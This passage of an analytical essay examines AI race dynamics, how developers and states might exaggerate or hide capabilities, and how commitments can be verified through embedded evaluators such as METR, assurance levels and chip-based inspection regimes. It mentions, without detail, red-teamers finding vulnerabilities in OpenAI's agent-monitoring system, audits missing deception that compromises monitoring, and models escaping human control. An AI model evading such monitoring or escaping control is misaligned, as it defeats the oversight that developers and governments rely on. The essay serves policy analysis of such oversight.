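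OpenAI proposed perplexity just when its own models' perplexity was falling quickly, so a limit could soon hold it back as well. The choice of test text also matters. If OpenAI's models are especially good at predicting OpenAI's code, testing them on that code would improve the company's ranking but also bring it closer to a limit. A company might therefore want to use one text to impress investors and another for the regulator. The level of the limit matters even more, and OpenAI has not proposed a number.

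### Reasons to exaggerate and to hide

A developer seeking money or staff wants to seem ahead. It may also hope that rivals will give up trying to catch up, and a government may hope that looking strong will deter its enemies. But exaggerating can backfire. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when the country had very few that could reach the United States. The boasts fed American fears of a "missile gap" and helped to justify an American build-up.

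A developer has reason to understate its capabilities when greater capability brings restrictions. Officials justified the June 2026 order against Anthropic partly by saying that no other model on the market was more capable than Mythos. A state might also hide progress so that its rivals don't speed up, steal its work or attack.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 role-playing games in which people played governments and AI companies. Companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down, and the losing side in a race often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. A leader that expected such an attack would want to conceal how close it was to deployment. This evidence is weak because it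 comes from the recollections of three people who ran the games, and players may take risks with imaginary countries that they would not take with real ones.

A developer that overstates or understates its lead can spoil a negotiation. Suppose a trailing developer would accept a freeze at current levels if it were no more than six months behind. If the leader is three months ahead but has told investors it is a year ahead, the follower refuses a freeze that would have suited both. If the leader is nine months ahead but admits to only three, the follower agrees, and may withdraw when it learns the truth. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states can end up fighting for the same reason. Each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has a motive to misrepresent them, so they may fail to find a bargain that both would prefer to war.

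Addressing several audiences at once can make a developer more honest. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a speaker who would mislead either of two listeners in private may gain nothing by lying to both in public. When a company publicly calls its model extraordinary, regulators hear the claim too. Public claims may therefore deserve a little more trust than private briefings, provided that investors and officials hear the same statements.

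### Does more information make a race safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, concludes that rivals who know more about each other will behave less safely. In its model, each team has a fixed ability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning safely is worth 1. Seeing a rival win safely is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

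Suppose there are two teams, and each one's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *m*. The model then gives these levels of safety for the winner, up to a maximum of 1:

- If neither team knows any abilities, including its own, *s* = *m* ÷ 2*e*.
- If each team knows only its own ability, *c*, *s* = *c* ÷ (1 + *e*).
- If both abilities are public and the leader is ahead by *d*, *s* = *d* ÷ *e*.

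The average chance of disaster in three examples is:

| What teams know | *e* = 1, *m* = 1 | *e* = 1, *m* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own ability | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Both abilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know its own or its rivals' abilities gains only a small chance of winning by cutting safety, so it cuts less than a team that knows it is weak and must take risks to have any chance. When abilities are public, the danger depends on how close the race is, because a leader with a large lead can be careful, while one that is barely ahead has to abandon nearly all its precautions.

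In these examples, information does the most harm when teams learn their own ability. Real developers already know a good deal about theirs, so comparing the last two rows is more relevant to them. Learning about the rival makes no difference on average in the first example, raises the risk in the second and lowers it in the third. The model is therefore a reason to be careful about publishing capability figures, but it does not show that publishing them generally makes a race more dangerous.

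Those results also depend on the strong assumptions that only one team wins, safety always reduces speed, everyone calculates perfectly, and the teams cannot make agreements. The last assumption matters most for a pacing proposal, because the proposal's supporters want the information to make an agreement possible.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of experts, and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of winning safely. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does. In a middle range of severity, each prefers to pause only if the other does.

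In their model, uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain. As a simplified example, suppose two equally matched states value winning safely at 1, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −*C*, and winning by racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, worth 0.5. A state that races alone and is certain to win expects 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so it races unless *C* is above about 2.3. If it has only a 70% chance of winning, it expects 0.7 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), and pausing is better once *C* is above about 0.9.

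Roussel and colleagues mainly consider uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take. Both states still know how far apart they are, so the model does not cover what happens when one hides its progress. Uncertainty about who is ahead could have a similar effect, since it too would make a sprint less certain to succeed. But it could also lead a frightened government to assume that its rival is about to win. The model treats governments as two unified players with a single choice and leaves out such mistakes.

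Both models concern information about capability, which is different from information about conduct, such as whether a rival has really paused. In the middle range of the moratorium model, each state wants to pause but fears that the other is racing, so learning that the rival has stopped makes it safer to stop too. Han and colleagues' punishers likewise needed to know who had cheated, not who was ahead. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A shared perplexity limit would supply some of this information, but a developer that proved it was below the limit by publishing its exact score would also show its rivals how close the race was.

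## Can a commitment be checked without exposing secrets?

An outsider who checks whether a developer is keeping a promise usually learns other things too, such as how the developer trains its models or how well it guards them. Governments face the same problem when they admit weapons inspectors. Under this transparency–security trade-off, access that proves compliance can also expose secrets a rival could use, so even developers and governments that mean to keep their word have an honest reason to refuse an inspection.

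### Enough access, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models two states, one that could build new weapons and a rival that watches it. In each round, the rival either takes costly action, such as attacking or arming itself, or offers terms for settling their disputes. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors and accept the terms, and then whether to arm in secret. Arming costs money and may fail, but if it succeeds, the rival has to offer better terms. Without a deal, the first state arms whenever it can. Both would gain if the first state held back in return for better terms, because neither would have to pay for an arms race or a war.

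In the model, such deals fail because inspectors checking whether a state is arming also learn things that would help their own side in a conflict. Fear of cheating alone isn't enough to prevent a deal. If inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, it could open every building. The other side would then spot cheating at once, and a deal would be possible however tempting the cheating was.

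Let *p* be the chance that monitoring catches a cheat. It has to be high enough that the inspected state does better by complying, and low enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned:

*p*(min) ≤ *p* ≤ *p*(max)

If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a state gains 30 from secret arming if it goes undetected and loses 70 if it is caught, which happens with probability *p*. The state complies when 30(1 − *p*) − 70*p* ≤ 0, so *p* must be at least 30%. Suppose also that inspections reveal secrets worth 20*p* to an inspecting state that turns on its partner, and that it would lose 8 by ending the deal. It keeps the deal when 20*p* ≤ 8, so *p* can be at most 40%. Both states keep the deal when *p* is between 30% and 40%. If the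 secrets were worth 40*p*, the maximum would drop to 20% and there would be no deal. The two states could make a deal possible by raising the loss from being caught to 170, which lowers the minimum to 15%, or by designing inspections that reveal less.

Coe and Vaynman's test cases include the negotiations that produced the missile treaty of 1987. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not reliably track them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the Americans proposed intrusive inspections at a single production site. They also devised a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the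 plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect military power.

The case fits the model, since a treaty became possible once the inspections revealed less. But it doesn't isolate the cause, because Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, had other reasons to want better relations with the West. The Soviet reassessment is also a warning that officials can invoke security to protect themselves from embarrassment.

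### Why AI is hard to inspect

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the technology. Political scientists have sorted 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look exposes much that has nothing to do with the agreement.

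Nuclear technology is difficult in only one of these ways. The same plant can enrich fuel for a reactor or a bomb, but the nuclear industry is fairly isolated, so inspectors learn little about a country's other forces. Spacecraft were difficult in both ways by the late 1970s. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and both military and commercial users depended on satellites. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans considered the shuttle civilian but struggled to find an acceptable way to prove it. Talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

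AI probably poses the same problem as spacecraft. A military model can look much like a commercial one, and an inspector who examined either closely enough to tell them apart might learn how to copy it. States could instead agree to restrict what they do with AI rather than what they possess, and watch for the effects. But this would reveal a breach only after the damage was done, which helps little if the danger is a model that escapes human control.

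This pessimism applies most strongly to limits on military uses. A limit on frontier training is easier to check in one respect. Such training needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so an inspector can find a large data centre much as one can find an enrichment plant. But it is difficult to establish what the chips are doing without learning everything else about the model.

### What embedded evaluators can see

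Companies have begun to test how much outside access they can tolerate. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and that METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

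The team cannot see customer data or legally privileged communications. It also normally cannot see the models' architecture, because evaluators may work with other developers and Anthropic fears leaks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a way to be publicly accountable without publishing information that malicious actors or competitors could use.

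METR limits access to confidential information among its own staff. Researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. METR sorts confidential information into six levels, and at the most restricted level only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing (METR, 2026). These precautions matter because an evaluator trusted by several developers is an attractive target for spies. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

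UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. In the bottom tier, organisations such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them. Readers of a published review therefore can't tell whether Anthropic blocked a less favourable one.

OpenAI promised similar access in September, but in October it was still finalising contracts, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. It had also just fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and no public evidence settles who is right. The same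 message to an evaluator can be helpful candour or a leak, so staff need to know beforehand what they may share. Anthropic encourages its employees to treat the METR team like colleagues who work on the same risks.

OpenAI let a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spend three weeks attacking its system for monitoring AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in the spring, with similar results.

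Even with full access, six people would have far more material than they could read. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell still considered the arrangement a real step, but thought it should grow as the models become more capable. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and concedes that the parallel is imperfect. An important difference is that a bank cannot remove its examiners.

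### Four levels of assurance

What an audit proves depends on how far the auditor has to take the company's word. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Length and rough cost | Could detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
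| AAL-2 | Several months; about $1 million or more | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Even relatively small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

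Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable in January 2026 and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain business from mandatory audits. But if the estimates are roughly right, an auditing law could cost far less than the $20 million a year assumed in the earlier example of how audits burden small companies.

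METR's work at Anthropic seems to fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3. METR has continuing and unusually broad access, but AAL-3 requires the authority to examine any system or decision, and Anthropic has kept some areas closed. An embedded evaluator can check pacing claims about known projects, such as whether Anthropic postponed its next training run from November to January. To be reasonably confident that a developer had no large secret run, an auditor would need both AAL-3 access or higher and reliable records of what the developer's chips were doing.

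### Is METR independent?

Sacks's charge that METR is entangled with Anthropic combines several alleged ties, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

In a post that drew millions of views, the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) claimed that METR depends on the growth of more than $7 billion in Anthropic shares held by the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, the figure could come from a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had given away a stake of up to 0.8% of Anthropic, a company worth $965 billion in May. Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought "no personal benefit".

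That reply addresses Moskovitz's own wealth but not METR's finances. If a foundation's assets rise with Anthropic's value, the groups it supports have some interest in Anthropic's success. But evidence that this money reaches METR in significant amounts is missing. METR's website names many of its funders, but not all. It lists neither Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, nor Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Bass's conclusion that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" goes far beyond this evidence.

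A less publicised funding tie is better documented. Townhall points out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, and METR acknowledges funding recommended by that fund. METR's list of supporters gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how much METR would lose if such donors left, but it includes a wide range of others, among them the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute.

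METR says it accepts no money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. The rule on employees has apparently become stricter. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, other than senior decision-makers, if these made up less than half its funding. She also acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR still uses the companies' models extensively for free, and it needs them for its research. Anthropic says its evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, and free access to its models is somewhat at odds with that standard.

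METR is reportedly linked to Karnofsky through Open Philanthropy. The American Conservative notes that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, but offers no evidence that he has influenced METR's conclusions.

Social ties may matter more, because they can exist without any payment. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Because these ties extend to several companies, they are a better reason to suspect METR of going easy on developers in general than of favouring Anthropic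 over OpenAI.

METR replies that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority and that it discloses any conflicts it cannot remove. Its record gives this claim some support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey with problems such as sample size and framing. But a few critical reviews cannot prove that METR is impartial, because a captured evaluator might still criticise an argument while avoiding a finding that would stop a release.

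Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic has partly answered this by giving up its veto over METR's reports. Throwing METR out after a critical report would also embarrass the company, though the prospect of embarrassment restrains it less than a law would.

Accenture has almost the opposite problem. It is outside the small world of AI safety, but Anthropic pays for its evaluation work. The two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. (The $1 billion may not be Accenture's fee. Tom's Guide, unlike The American Conservative, says each company expects to invest at least that much in AI safety over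 five years.) Using both evaluators is safer than relying on one, because one's friendships with developers and the other's wish to keep a client are unlikely to produce exactly the same blind spots.

### Checks between states

An evaluator at Anthropic depends on the company's cooperation. The United States and China would each have to assume that the other might try to deceive inspectors, which is why Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between them may need AAL-4. Governments would probably combine several methods:

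| Method | Would detect | Would miss | Would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large new data centres | What the chips are doing; small or well-hidden sites | Little that a rival's intelligence service could not already learn |
| A register of advanced chips | Large numbers of missing chips | Smuggled or secretly made chips | Each country's total computing power and where it is |
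| Inspections of data centres | Undeclared chips or tampering at the sites visited | Secret sites; work that leaves no trace between visits | Physical defences and perhaps unrelated military or commercial work |
| Records made by the chips themselves | Training runs above an agreed size | Runs on chips outside the system; methods that need less computing | In principle, only whether a run complied |

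The last method resembles the sensor in the missile treaty. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of it in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep enough information to prove to inspectors how it had produced that snapshot. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. Shavit designed the system to keep the model, its data and the training settings confidential.

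A system like this would have to withstand a government's attempts to tamper with the chips, and any flaw could expose the models it was meant to protect. As training became more efficient, a treaty would also need to lower its threshold regularly or add tests of the models, which would require more intrusive access.

Nuclear inspections are a somewhat encouraging precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets countries without nuclear weapons make reactor fuel if inspectors can confirm that none of it goes into bombs. West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which made a Soviet attack less likely. A country wrongly suspected of racing towards superintelligence could benefit from inspections in the same way.

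Nuclear inspectors' worst early failure was in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they mainly checked the sites that Iraq had declared and missed much of its secret weapons programme. Governments later agreed on a protocol that gave inspectors wider access, but joining it is voluntary. A chip register would have the same weakness if inspectors counted only the chips a government declared.

Mauricio Baker concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that, with enough preparation, checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones. Baker recommends developing secure ways to verify what chips are doing and setting up a partial inspection system early, so that governments can close the gaps quickly once they want to. This is more hopeful than the comparison with spacecraft, but Baker assumes that AI development uses thousands of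 specialised chips. If dangerous models ever need only a few, most of these methods will fail.

### How checking can become a weapon

A company that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most, and factory emissions are easier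 to measure than the safety of a frontier model.

Frontier developers could adopt most of these measures. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, use standard contract terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They would also create a body to audit the auditors and, at AAL-3, bar the audited company from paying for the audit. METR already meets the payment condition, but Accenture does not. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few organisations can yet do this work and developers have reason to limit how many organisations learn their secrets.

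Inspections can also serve as cover for spying. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons while the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. American officials took this as evidence that he was still hiding weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. The officials were wrong partly because they underestimated how much the inspections threatened Saddam.

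An AI agreement could go wrong in a similar way. A full Chinese chip register would help American officials judge their export controls and trace smuggled chips, so Beijing could refuse to provide one even if it meant to respect a limit on training. The two governments could agree not to punish anyone for chips declared at the start, or let an international body hold the register and report only whether each country was within the limit. Coe and Vaynman warn that a neutral inspector solves the problem only if both sides trust it to report cheating and resist infiltration, and the inspectors in Iraq were infiltrated. Companies face a similar risk that an evaluator will carry one developer's methods to another, which METR's separate teams and Anthropic's limits on architecture are meant to prevent.

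A government that doesn't want an agreement can demand access that its rival has to refuse, then blame the rival for the failure. The early American demand for inspections anywhere at any time would have suited that purpose, although Coe and Vaynman don't claim that this was its aim. A useful test is whether the side making the demand would accept the same inspections at home. American officials eventually decided they would not. The test is imperfect because the same access can harm one side more. Inspectors would learn more new information about a country that keeps most things secret than about one whose press and companies already publish a great deal.

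Refusing access can also be a tactic, because a party that is breaking its commitment can always claim that inspection would threaten its security. The best response is to offer a narrower check that addresses the stated objection. If China objected to foreign inspectors in its data centres, the United States could propose sealed devices that reported only the size of a training run, and accept the same devices in its own data centres. A government that rejected every alternative, even checks that would reveal almost nothing beyond whether it was complying, would give its rivals good reason to think it was hiding a breach.
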